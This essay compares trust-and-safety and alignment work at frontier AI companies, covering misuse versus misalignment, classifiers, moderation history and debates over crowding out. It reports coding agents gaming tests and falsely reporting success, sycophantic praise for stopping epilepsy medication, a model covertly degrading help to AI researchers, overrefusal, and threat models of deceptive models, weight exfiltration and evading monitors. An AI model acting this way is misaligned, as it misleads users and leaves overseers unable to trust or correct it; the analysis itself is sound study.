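# Trust-and-safety teams and alignment teams at frontier AI companies: who does what, and whether one helps or crowds out the other

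## Two kinds of safety work inside an AI company

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ trust-and-safety staff to prevent people from misusing their products and to keep the products from harming users. They also employ alignment staff to study whether the models might pursue goals that nobody intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do both kinds of work but divide them differently. Alignment is a branch of machine-learning research. Trust and safety grew out of the moderation of websites and chat rooms, a job that almost no technology company gave to a dedicated team before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA).

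People in the field disagree about whether trust-and-safety work helps alignment research or crowds it out. A company has a limited number of engineers and chips, and a product with hundreds of millions of users creates urgent safety problems every day, so some fear that research on less immediate problems will get too little of either. Others reply that work on the daily problems produces monitoring systems, data and experience that the researchers later use.

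### The terms

Trust and safety is the work of writing and enforcing rules against harmful content and conduct on a digital service. The term also covers the staff who do it, such as the people at an email provider who close spammers' accounts. David Sullivan, who directs the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, described the job on Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer's podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025) as dealing with "unwanted content and behavior on digital products and services". According to TSPA's *About Us*, the profession has more than 100,000 people worldwide, including moderators, fraud specialists and the staff who answer police requests. In *An Introduction to Trust and Safety*, Stamos (2026) tells his students that people often do harm with products that work exactly as their makers designed them. In an AI company, the safeguards team does this work, though some companies call it trust and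 safety, safety systems or product safety.

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including systems too capable for people to check directly. For example, they might look for a way to tell whether code written by a model is honest when it is too long for any human to read.

Trust-and-safety teams typically deal with misuse, and alignment teams with misalignment. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a hacker gets a model to help attack a power grid. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, whoever is using it, as when a model deliberately gives its overseers a convincing but wrong answer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separate the two by who the adversary is: the user in misuse, the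 AI in misalignment. They draw the line there because defences against bad people differ a good deal from defences against bad AI systems. They also recognise mistakes, where the AI causes harm without knowing it, and structural risks, where harm arises from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault. They warn that real cases mix these categories. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help smuggle its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company.

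Frontier-risk evaluation tests whether a new model could enable severe harm, for example by measuring how much further a novice gets towards a biological weapon with the model than with a search engine. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that a written policy forbids, such as a request for a nerve-gas recipe. A classifier is a model that labels text or behaviour, such as a small model that marks each message to a chatbot as allowed or forbidden.

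Frontier-risk evaluation falls partly under each kind of safety work. In the same round of tests, companies check whether a model can help with weapons and cyberattacks, which are misuse concerns, and whether it can copy itself or resist shutdown, which are misalignment concerns. *Positive Alignment* (2026) shows the same overlap in a table of harms and remedies. It lists refusal training and filters for help with weapons, human oversight and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) for misalignment, and capability evaluations for both.

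### A request for help with a pathogen

Anthropic's Safeguards team prepares for harmful requests, such as how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, long before a user sends them to Claude, the company's chatbot. The team writes the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may and may not do with Claude. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the team also discusses the model's behaviour with the fine-tuning teams, who run the later stages of training. Before release, the company works with government bodies and private firms to test how much the model would help someone trying to build a weapon.

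The next layer runs while the user waits for a reply. On Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, classifiers check for biology requests of this sort. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology and so could give a malicious user less help. If the activity looks like more than a stray question, Anthropic's investigators work out what the person was doing, ban the accounts involved and use the findings to improve the classifiers.

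Much of the difficulty is telling good purposes from bad. Scientists making a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would annoy honest users, and then rewrote the classifier's rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new rules cut biology-related diversions to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, though requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger them.

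All this is a safeguards team's problem because the danger comes from the user. A model that answered the question would not need to have goals of its own to cause harm, because it would be helping the wrong person. The remedies are the usual trust-and-safety ones, such as rules, filters and bans, and they involve the usual trade-off between missing culprits and blocking innocent users. They can also sit outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, version 5.1, covers one model released in two forms, Fable and Mythos, with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it expected the two forms in the earlier pair to be about equally well aligned, since they shared the same underlying model.

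### A coding agent that disables a test

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with software tools, to fix a bug. She gives it a set of tests, which are short programs that check whether the code works. After several attempted fixes fail, the agent disables the test that keeps failing and reports that all tests pass.

Models have done almost exactly this. In 2025 Anthropic noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally wrote code that just returned the values the tests expected, or changed the tests to match its code, usually after several failed attempts at a real solution. Newer models still cheat, though less often. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports how often models cheated on coding problems that have no solution. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20% when its instructions discouraged cheating.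 The older Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively.

Researchers call this reward hacking. The model passes the test in a way that defeats the test's purpose. A common cause is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) calls goal misspecification, where the objective that developers specify doesn't fully capture the goal they have in mind. For example, if developers want working code but reward a model for passing tests, the model can learn to pass the tests without writing code that works.

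A safeguards team can do little here. The user is honest, and she is the one harmed. No usage policy forbids editing a test, which programmers often do for good reasons, and there is nobody to ban. The problem lies in the model, so alignment researchers have to work out why training produced this habit, how to reward the right behavior instead, and how to catch the trick in work that no human will read line by line.

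Refusal training does not help much either. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out that withholding a dangerous text averts the harm because the text itself is the harm. But an agent that refuses the whole repair job leaves the programmer's bug unfixed. She needs an agent that acts within limits, and the paper sets out three conditions that each action *a* must meet at once, written C(a) ∧ R(a) ∧ B(a). C requires that the action accomplish what the user intended, R that it stay within the authority she granted, and B that no outsider has taken control of the agent by planting instructions. Disabling the test fails C because she wanted working code. It also fails R if she never allowed the agent to change the tests.

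The team responsible for a safety problem may still not be the team that owns the systems used to address it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it put misalignment monitoring on all outside use of the model that involves tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the monitor inspects the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has gone beyond the user's instructions, and can pause or stop the work. A trust-and-safety engineer would find this combination of automatic detection and enforcement on live traffic familiar, although here it is applied to the model's behavior instead of the user's.

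### A dangerous answer that aims to please

Some failures are hard to classify this way. For example, a user writes that she has stopped taking her epilepsy tablets because she feels so well, and asks whether she did the right thing. The chatbot congratulates her on listening to her body, and she is delighted with the answer.

Bengio and colleagues call this tendency sycophancy: the model flatters or validates its users even when that means giving them inaccurate or harmful information. It isn't misuse, because the user means no harm to anyone. Whether it is misalignment, as Shah and colleagues define it, depends on what the model knew. If it had the medical facts and praised her anyway, the case is misalignment, because their definition includes biases that a model picks up in training and acts on as if by instinct. If it had the facts wrong, the case is a mistake. Nobody can tell which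 from the conversation alone. In the Stanford lecture slides *Value Alignment*, Hu (2026) uses sycophancy to show that the target of alignment is unclear, because what a user intends, what she prefers and what would be good for her can differ.

A safeguards team has reason to take the case because a vulnerable user may come to harm, and its staff already work with outside experts on self-harm and mental health. Alignment researchers also have reason to take it, because the likely cause is a training process that rewards approval. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) lists sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with dangerous requests together in one table of model failures.

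That last entry complicates the pathogen case. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5 counted cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, so a model that helped the would-be poisoner would have been both misused and misaligned by that standard. But developers still have to address the two problems separately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. If they are right, success at alignment adds to the safeguards team's work.

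### Who says "AI safety", and what they mean

The shared name "AI safety" adds to the confusion. Alex Stamos, an adjunct lecturer who co-teaches Stanford's *CS 152 Trust and Safety* (2026), divides the people who use it into four communities, shown here slightly reworded from *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026).

| Community | Focus | Time horizon | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Existential risk, artificial general intelligence | 4–25 years | Could AI kill us? |
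| Fairness | Bias, accountability | Current systems | Does AI discriminate? |
| Trust and safety | Platform abuse, moderation | Immediate | How do people misuse AI? |
| AI security | Attacks, exploitation | Operational | How can attackers break AI? |

Another of Stamos's slides sorts the problems by who causes the harm. In alignment the AI system itself causes it, and in trust and safety a human using AI as a tool does. Shah and colleagues apply nearly the same test. To show what trust-and-safety jobs look like, Stamos shows an OpenAI job advertisement next to one from the chat service Discord. The OpenAI recruit would investigate abuse and fraud on the platform and respond to incidents as they happen.

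Stamos belongs to one of the four communities, and his view reflects that. He tells students that trust-and-safety people have decades of practice with problems the AI safety field is "just discovering". This is a fair point about fraud, harassment and child protection, but a weaker one about a model that deceives its overseers, because social networks offer no close precedent. His time horizons are also out of date. He describes alignment's core concern as a capable system that finds unintended ways to satisfy its objective, which the coding agent already does. The two kinds of work still differ reasonably clearly in who causes the harm, but no longer in when it occurs.

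### Three claims

Arguments about the two kinds of team tend to run three claims together.

1. Products crowd out all safety work. The company puts its staff, chips and executive attention into building and selling, and both kinds of safety team go short.
2. Safeguards work crowds out alignment research. Resources meant for "safety" go into filters and bans, and less remains for the study of misalignment.
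3. Safeguards work builds capacity for alignment research. Methods, tools, data or habits from the fight against misuse prove useful against misalignment, an effect known as transfer.

In the first two claims, crowding out means that one activity takes staff, computing power, attention or authority that another would otherwise have had. The two claims need different evidence. If a company takes chips from alignment researchers to serve paying customers, that supports the first claim but not the second. The second would need signs that the safeguards team gained what the alignment team lost, or that managers looked at a good set of filters and decided that safety was taken care of.

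The second and third claims can both be true of the same company. A classifier project might take two good researchers away from alignment for a year and produce a monitoring system that alignment researchers use for the next five. The dispute is then about which effect is larger, and about what the two researchers would otherwise have done that year, which nobody can observe.

The evidence varies in quality. Published arguments give reasons to expect crowding out or transfer, but they can't establish how much of either occurs. Career histories show which people and methods came from social media, and where in the company they ended up. Company documents set out each team's duties, but in wording chosen for the public. Former employees can describe pressures that these documents leave out, though people who resign in protest are hardly a random sample. Figures on the allocation of computing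 power, where published, are the closest available measure of priorities. Reorganisations allow a before-and-after comparison, but companies seldom change one thing at a time. The case of sycophancy and emotional dependence makes it possible to follow a single problem through both kinds of team. Technical experiments test transfer most directly, by trying a tool built to counter misuse on a misaligned model, but a tool that works in the laboratory may never be adopted by the other team.

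## The arguments that safeguards work helps or displaces alignment research

In September 2025 Dave Orr, who had just left Google DeepMind to lead Anthropic's Safeguards team, posted a job advertisement on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. In *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* (2025), he asked for machine-learning engineers to build the systems that check every exchange with Claude Opus for dangerous content. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 that May under ASL-3, a set of stricter protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases a model's required safeguards on its capabilities.

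One commenter argued that most people who could do the job could do something better, because preventing misuse through Anthropic's own service lowers P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, much less than work on misalignment does. Stein-Perlman (2025) had given similar reasons two weeks earlier in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*.

The critic's reasoning amounts to multiplying four numbers. The first is M, the total risk of catastrophe from misuse. Only a share s of M runs through companies' own services, where the company keeps the weights and can filter requests and answers, and Anthropic accounts for only a share a of that. If an extra engineer there can remove a fraction r of Anthropic's portion, hiring her lowers the total risk by about M × s × a × r. The critic thought M was smaller than the risk from misalignment, and that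 the other three numbers were small as well. With invented figures, if half of all misuse risk ran through company services and a fifth of that half through Anthropic, a flawless Safeguards team at Anthropic would remove a tenth of the total misuse risk.

Orr agreed that alignment work was extremely important, but he thought the benefits of safeguards work would spread further than the critic suggested. He replied that companies copy one another's protections, and that Anthropic's had influenced him while he was at Google DeepMind. Another commenter thought that people worried about misalignment should by default work on it directly, but that the critic had left out the main reason to work on safeguards, which was that the methods, and perhaps the policies and internal politics, might carry over to misalignment.

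### How well the critic's premises hold up

The claim that misuse is the smaller risk is mostly a judgement. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of a serious risk of a major attack that could kill millions of people. The critic could accept this and still put misalignment first, because even millions of deaths would barely change P(doom) unless they led to something worse. But that ranking depends heavily on using P(doom) as the measure. Someone who counts expected deaths over the next ten years might use the same forecasts and rank the two risks the other way.

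How close companies are to solving misuse is a more factual question. In August 2025 Stein-Perlman thought they largely knew what to do about it, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their classifiers were hard to evade. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own classifiers. xAI reported that its model refused nearly all harmful requests, but he found that it did not refuse direct requests about making sarin. Orr called the work a hard modelling task, especially in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing. Safeguards have also hindered users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, they blocked almost all questions from biologists.

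Stein-Perlman also expected everyone to notice serious misuse before it became catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering their models widely. This is plausible for fraud and hacking, where small cases tend to come before large ones, but the first successful attack with an engineered pathogen could be catastrophic. The argument also relies on a guess that managers under pressure would withdraw their company's main product.

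The premise about weights is the easiest to check. The critic put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months. Once open-weight models catch up, a criminal can download a comparable model and remove its protections. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly tuned to lack safeguards.

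So a filter on a closed model delays misuse of each new capability, probably by months. The value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses the time, for example to patch software before attackers get an equally good hacking tool. Safeguards teams may also partly determine how long the delay lasts. Orr later commented that open-model companies keep up largely by distillation, training their own models on the outputs of frontier ones. If he is right, a team that catches customers copying outputs in bulk could lengthen the delay, and the critic's s would be larger than it looks.

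The risk of theft is harder to judge. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* places most AI labs at level 2 or 3 on a security scale on which level 5 is needed to hold off the most capable states, and suggests that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. That supports the critic's fear, though the claim that powerful models will be stolen by default is still a forecast. But it also supports a different conclusion from the critic's. If stolen weights are the main weakness in the defences against misuse, the natural remedy is to hire security engineers, and the risk of theft is no reason to favour alignment researchers over them.

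The evidence on whether protections spread between companies is mixed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies began publishing such policies in September 2023 and that twelve have done so. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each announced that a model might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they had added safeguards. The companies may have copied one another, as Orr's experience suggests, but they may also have reached the same level of capability at about the same time and faced the same problem.

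Weak safeguards at one company can also lead others to weaken theirs. Stein-Perlman quotes clauses in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that let each company relax or reconsider its protections if competitors don't match them. The critic expected misalignment research to spread more easily, but that depends on whether the work is published and adopted, which safeguards teams can aim for too. When a commenter asked whether Anthropic would keep sharing its safeguards research, Orr said it certainly planned to.

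### How safeguards work could help

A commenter in the LessWrong thread made a modest case that safeguards work transfers to alignment. The commenter had no strong view on how much an extra person on the Safeguards team would help with misalignment, but thought it reasonable to expect about as much benefit as from somewhat thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially if the person set out to build things that would transfer. Ryan Greenblatt had reached a similar position in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. He thought most research on misuse through a company's service was less valuable for most people to work on than preventing an AI takeover. But he thought the methods he proposed would transfer well to AI control, an approach that tries to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is working against its overseers.

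Safeguards and alignment teams can most obviously share methods. A monitor that catches a user seeking instructions for making a pathogen has much in common with one that catches an agent hiding a back door in a program, because both have to find rare, well-disguised events in a huge amount of ordinary text without raising so many false alarms that people stop looking. *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team* describes a single group responsible for developing monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. But a user who wants to evade a monitor has to probe it from outside, while a misaligned model that writes much of its developer's code might help build it. Only experiments can show how much this difference matters.

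Released products also produce data. The same Anthropic team expected its links with the wider Safeguards organisation to provide rapid feedback on whether its solutions worked and to help it identify early warning signs of misalignment. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes "putting up bumpers", which means building many largely independent lines of defence so that developers can catch a misaligned model and correct course. One of these is monitoring soon after release. A company that already watches its traffic for weapons requests has the logs and staff to start on this. But Stein-Perlman is particularly concerned about a future model that turns on its developer while still in internal use, for instance by hacking the data centre, and a system that watches only customers would miss that.

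The political route is the most speculative. Policies like Anthropic's require certain protections before a model with certain dangerous capabilities can be released. Once managers have accepted that a failed misuse test can delay a launch, alignment researchers may find it easier to get a launch delayed when a model deceives its testers. The company would already be used to asking for evidence before a launch, and would already employ people whose job is to object.

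Anthropic's own record gives some reason for doubt. According to Stein-Perlman, the company narrowed its security standard just before it had to meet it, by excluding attacks from insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. This is a precedent for weakening a requirement that is about to apply. Requirements about misalignment are also vaguer than those about misuse, because there is no agreed test for a model's goals. In a discussion on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, one participant expected any safety case for misalignment to come down to what Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan consider reasonable. The policy has since changed again. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version keeps the ASL-3 protections across Anthropic's models and adds a risk report every three to six months. These reports could let alignment researchers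 put their objections on record, but would not give them the power to stop a release.

### How it could get in the way

Both kinds of team want people who can train and test models. Orr asked for a strong background in machine learning but did not require experience in safety work, so a good candidate might have gone to either. Managers can also move between the two. Stanford Law School's *David Orr* lists his title at Google DeepMind as Director of Engineering for AI Safety and Alignment. But the critic's advice assumes that someone good at building classifiers would be about as good at open-ended research on misalignment, and that an alignment team would have a place for her. If neither is true, the safeguards job may draw her away from a product team or another company instead, with no loss to alignment research.

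Much the same is true of computing power. Running detectors over every exchange uses chips that the company might otherwise have used to serve customers. Training new detectors is more likely to compete with research. An outsider can't tell whether the chips come from research or customer service without knowing how the company divides them. A company could also fund safeguards generously because misuse threatens its sales, without taking anything from alignment.

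Urgent incidents can draw attention away from long-term research. In June 2026 users discovered that Anthropic had built Fable 5 to detect requests related to developing frontier language models and to give less effective help without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a huge outcry, after which Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Somebody had to drop other work to deal with that. A project on how to oversee models in five years' time is the easiest work to put off, because it rarely has a deadline this week. The restriction could also plausibly interfere with alignment research directly, by affecting outside researchers who train language models to study misalignment.

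Managers can also track safeguards with numbers. A team can report that its filter blocked 99 of 100 test attacks, up from 95 last month. Nobody can give a comparable figure for whether a model would betray its developers, so executives may take progress on safeguards as evidence about alignment. Stein-Perlman found something similar in xAI's plan for misalignment. The plan was to measure how often a model lies or flatters in certain situations and then train or prompt it to be more honest, but a model that schemes subtly could pass those tests.

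Commercial pressure may make this worse or better. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. *What just happened?* gives a much darker account, in which the alignment community let the boundary between its research and capabilities work wear away, partly because its members were afraid to criticise powerful people. The two accounts may describe the same change. Rinehart's argument is convincing for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that ignores instructions. It is much less convincing for a fault that stays hidden until the model has the power to act on it, because customers won't pay extra to fix a problem they haven't seen.

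### Harm to the people who use the products now

Many people reject the premise of these arguments, that safeguards work is valuable mainly for what it does about catastrophe. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has duties to the people who use it, and to anyone those users harm, whether or not safeguards work helps alignment research. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, takes a similar view in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, including ordinary chatbot errors. According to cybersecurity researchers, criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data.

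Khlaaf reverses the usual charge of crowding out, complaining that concern with distant catastrophe displaces the protection of users. This complaint can apply within a safeguards team as well as between teams. Another Anthropic job advertisement, *Privacy Research Engineer, Safeguards*, labels the department "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", which suggests the traditional range of duties. But Orr's advertisement emphasized biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. An engineer who spends the year on pathogen filters cannot spend it on fraud or harassment, or on research into deception.

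The critic and Khlaaf could agree on every fact and still disagree about how to weigh duties to particular people against risks to everyone. Someone who ranks problems by their effect on the probability of extinction will give little weight to a wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company. Others will answer that the death has already happened while extinction is conjecture, and that a company can't excuse failing to protect a customer by pointing to its research on something else. Uncertainty favors this second position, because a team can see whether its self-harm policy works and revise it within months. But uncertainty doesn't settle the question, since even a small chance of a very large loss can justify a great deal of effort to prevent it.

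Trust-and-safety practitioners also complain that AI companies are relearning what social media companies painfully learned. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws on her experience at TikTok and the game developer Rockstar to criticize the trust-and-safety and AI safety communities for holding separate conversations instead of sharing what they know. She recalls that early content moderation teams often built systems without considering cultural context, so they removed too much in some places and too little in others. Platforms improved when they brought regional specialists and subject experts into the teams that made decisions. She wants AI companies to do the same, for example by including child development experts in decisions about products for minors and mental health professionals in decisions about companion chatbots.

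*What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) compares the rules companies publish for social media and for AI. Carozza and Nossel both sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta publishes about 80 pages of community standards for its social networks but only a little over three pages of rules for its AI, and OpenAI's guidelines ran to just over 1,000 words. OpenAI offered its products in more than 150 countries, but every member of its new mental health council came from North America except one Briton. Carozza and Nossel want users to be able to object to false or harmful answers, get a reply, and reach a person in severe cases.

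These criticisms apply more strongly to product policy than to alignment research. Vykhrest accepts that alignment and interpretability pose new technical problems, and she credits Anthropic and OpenAI with putting subject experts on their safety teams. Neither article gives an example of an alignment project that failed for lack of social media experience. But some of the lessons also apply to alignment research. Vykhrest notes that technology companies had no formal way to share intelligence about threats until they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, after years of Islamic State material on their services. Its members share hashes, digital fingerprints that let one platform recognise a file another has already identified. Given that history, Orr seems optimistic in hoping that good safeguards will spread by imitation, as does the critic in hoping the same of alignment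 research. Vykhrest also observes that policies made in a crisis tended to be blunt. Alignment researchers therefore have a reason to care how well the safeguards team handles emergencies, since a badly handled one may produce rules that everybody has to work under.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Growth in a safeguards team is consistent with several of these hypotheses, so headcount alone does little to distinguish them. It is more useful to know where the new staff came from and whether anyone outside the team uses what they build. The table adds Khlaaf's complaint to the three claims about crowding out and transfer.

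| Hypothesis | Staffing | Complaints | Tools | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products crowd out all safety work | Launches pull people and chips away from both kinds of safety team | Both kinds of staff object to rushed tests and missing resources | Teams build safety tools only when a launch requires them | Misuse and misalignment both get worse as products multiply |
| Safeguards work crowds out alignment research | Alignment teams lose the people and chips that safeguards teams gain | Alignment staff report that managers treat good filters as proof of safety | Monitors cover users' conduct but not the model's | Misuse falls while misalignment stays the same or grows |
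| Safeguards work builds capacity for alignment research | People move in both directions, or work on joint projects | Alignment staff ask for more access to safeguards data and systems | Alignment staff adopt monitors first built against misuse | Tools built against misuse catch misaligned behaviour, at less cost than new ones |
| Work on catastrophic risk crowds out protection of present users | Weapons specialists join while teams for fraud, self-harm and appeals stay small | Users and moderators report harms and get no answer | Filters work well on pathogens and poorly on everyday abuse | Scores on weapons tests improve while ordinary harms continue |

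## How trust-and-safety staff and methods entered AI companies

Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords. He joined the company's original team of moderators, wrote its first systematic content policies and built the team that still maintains them. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*, he left Facebook in 2013 and joined Airbnb in 2015, where he set up the community policy team and later also took charge of quality and training for the trust staff. He left Airbnb in 2021 and worked for OpenAI as a consultant before becoming its head of trust and safety.

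That was in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, and he stayed for less than a year and a half. NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* (2023) reports that he resigned because the job had come to conflict with raising his young children. He cited his hours, not staff or computing power, so his resignation is weak evidence for or against crowding out.

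In March 2024, Willner argued in *Moderating AI and moderating with AI* that companies steer their models with techniques that have a lot in common with content moderation. Judging that claim requires knowing how moderation worked before chatbots.

### From a written rule to a banned account

A moderation system starts with a policy. Around 2010, Facebook's restrictions on nudity led to a public argument over breastfeeding photographs. The difficulty was getting a moderation system to tell breastfeeding from other nudity consistently. Willner found the policy question of whether mothers should be able to post the photographs uninteresting.

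The company turns its policy into detailed instructions for reviewers, which might cover questions such as whether a photograph still counts as breastfeeding once the baby has fallen asleep. Willner called the published rules "basically like PR" for these instructions. The instructions have to be short, because a reviewer who makes 1,000 decisions a day has no time to consult a 100-page document. Willner put the practical limit at five or six pages. When Facebook first sent nudity moderation to a team in India, the instructions listed particular things to remove, plus anything else that was sexually explicit. A moderator immediately began taking down photographs of people kissing and holding hands.

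Next, reviewers label examples as breaking the rule or not. Facebook once asked 12 full-time employees, each with a year's experience, to classify child sexual abuse material without consulting one another. They agreed about 40% of the time, on a subject where most people would expect consensus. Willner did not say whether he meant all twelve or any two of them. If he meant all twelve, each employee could still be fairly reliable, because twelve people who each independently gave the standard answer 93% of the time would all give it on only about 42% (0.93¹²) of the items. If he meant any two, the labels from a classifier trained on one employee's decisions would usually differ from those of each of the other eleven.

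Engineers use the labels to train a classifier, which predicts what a reviewer would decide about a new item. It works much faster than a person and spares people from looking at the worst material. But it also learns the reviewers' mistakes, and it gives a score, such as a 95% chance that the item breaks the rule, without a reason. Each policy change can require tens of thousands of new labels, so the classifier tends to lag behind the rules.

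Trust-and-safety teams need a separate tool to find copies of known material. In *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) quote a trust-and-safety worker they call Josh, who was removing Islamic State execution videos in about 2014. Each time his team took one down, somebody uploaded it again. Even a thousand more people could not have kept up, so he asked the engineers for a tool that would find every copy of a given video.

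Once the company finds a violation, it can delete the post, suspend the account or tell the police. Telling the police is often the hardest to get right. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that the Canadian government threatened to intervene after OpenAI revealed that it had banned a person who carried out a deadly school shooting and had not informed the authorities.

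Users can then appeal, and a second reviewer looks at the case. An appeal works best when there is a stated reason that the user can dispute. A classifier's score doesn't include one, and the original reviewer may be unable to give one after making hundreds of other decisions the same day. Finally, the company publishes a report counting its removals and appeals. These counts are hard to interpret because a rise in removals can mean more abuse, better detection or a stricter rule.

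Anthropic now advertises jobs that cover many of these steps, and nearly all of the work would be familiar to a Facebook moderator. Its *Policy Manager, Harmful Persuasion* writes and maintains the rules on influence operations and manipulation. A *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse* collects examples of violations, maintains test sets and tunes classifiers, and needs at least three years' experience in trust and safety, content moderation or a related field. A *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* trains the models that detect harmful behaviour, and a *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, User Well-Being* manages the people who review content.

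### When the company's own model writes the text

An AI company can apply a rule before the text exists because its own model writes it, whereas a social network deals with text that other people have written. Staff collect requests, and either people or another model may sort the possible answers by whether they fit the policy. Staff then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs its developers want, to make the answers that fit more likely.

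Willner argues that this sorting is another form of content classification, with the same weaknesses. Before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI had taught the model that violence was bad, and at first it would not tell users facts about sharks or bears. A moderator who misreads a rule removes one post, and its author can object, but a model that has learned a rule too broadly gives worse answers to everyone who asks, many of whom won't know that a rule is responsible.

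The rules can stay in plain language. Willner and some of OpenAI's engineers got access to GPT-4 in August 2022, and within a week or two they had it sorting content according to a policy document. The model's decisions matched Willner's more than 90% of the time. He could reword a sentence of the policy and see at once what changed, without collecting new labels. The 90% measures agreement with one expert. It is not comparable with the 40% from Facebook, which came from different people doing a different task, but the time saved does not depend on either figure.

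He also had models give reasons for their decisions. After reading one explanation, he decided the model's interpretation of a policy was better than his own. For moderation, he did not think it mattered whether the stated reasons reflected how a model had actually reached its decision, as long as they helped him fix the policy. It does matter to alignment researchers. If they ask a coding agent why it disabled a test, a plausible but false explanation could hide the real reason, which is what they are looking for.

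In Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative-AI safety staff recalls that Facebook and Instagram could apply different standards to hosting a post, ranking it, recommending it and selling it as an advertisement, so staff could leave a doubtful post up without promoting it. A chatbot has no such layers, because the same model produces the material, chooses what to put first and suggests what the user might ask next. The former staff member felt that all the disputes from fifteen years of moderation had arrived at once.

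Trust-and-safety staff also lose some of their best evidence when they work on chatbots. On social networks, a misinformation classifier might be based mostly on how fast and in what pattern people reshared a post, and hardly at all on what the post said. Most chatbot conversations involve one person and one model, so there is no resharing to measure. Companies can still look for patterns across accounts, but they depend much more on the text itself.

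The same author says a rule can be applied to the user's request, in the model's training, or to the finished answer. The author thinks training should get most of the investment and that heavy use of output filters is a sign that something earlier has gone wrong. Forum AI has an interest in this conclusion, because it sells evaluations of models' answers and says its own work is mostly in training. The argument is strongest for ordinary users, who are better off with a sensible answer than a blocked one. It is weaker for determined attackers, because a separate filter still offers some protection after they get around the training.

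Some of the work has no close precedent on social networks. Willner singled out red teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something it shouldn't. People who evade a social network's filters might misspell a slur or hide text in an image, whereas a red teamer has a long conversation with the model and tries to persuade or bully it into complying.

AI companies also have a harder time disclaiming responsibility for harmful text than social networks, which can usually say that someone else wrote it. Air Canada argued before a civil tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. A mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense relationship with one of its chatbots, killed himself. A federal judge declined to accept the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's responses, and the parties settled in early 2026.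 This legal exposure gives an AI company a commercial reason to care about what its model says even when no user is trying to misuse it.

This supports a limited version of Willner's claim about alignment. Moderation and alignment training both depend on people, or models acting for them, sorting outputs into good and bad. Experience writing clear rules and measuring disagreement between reviewers should help with both. But sorting assumes that a competent reviewer can tell good from bad by reading the output. Alignment researchers are also trying to deal with work that no reviewer can check, and with models that might produce acceptable text for the wrong reasons.

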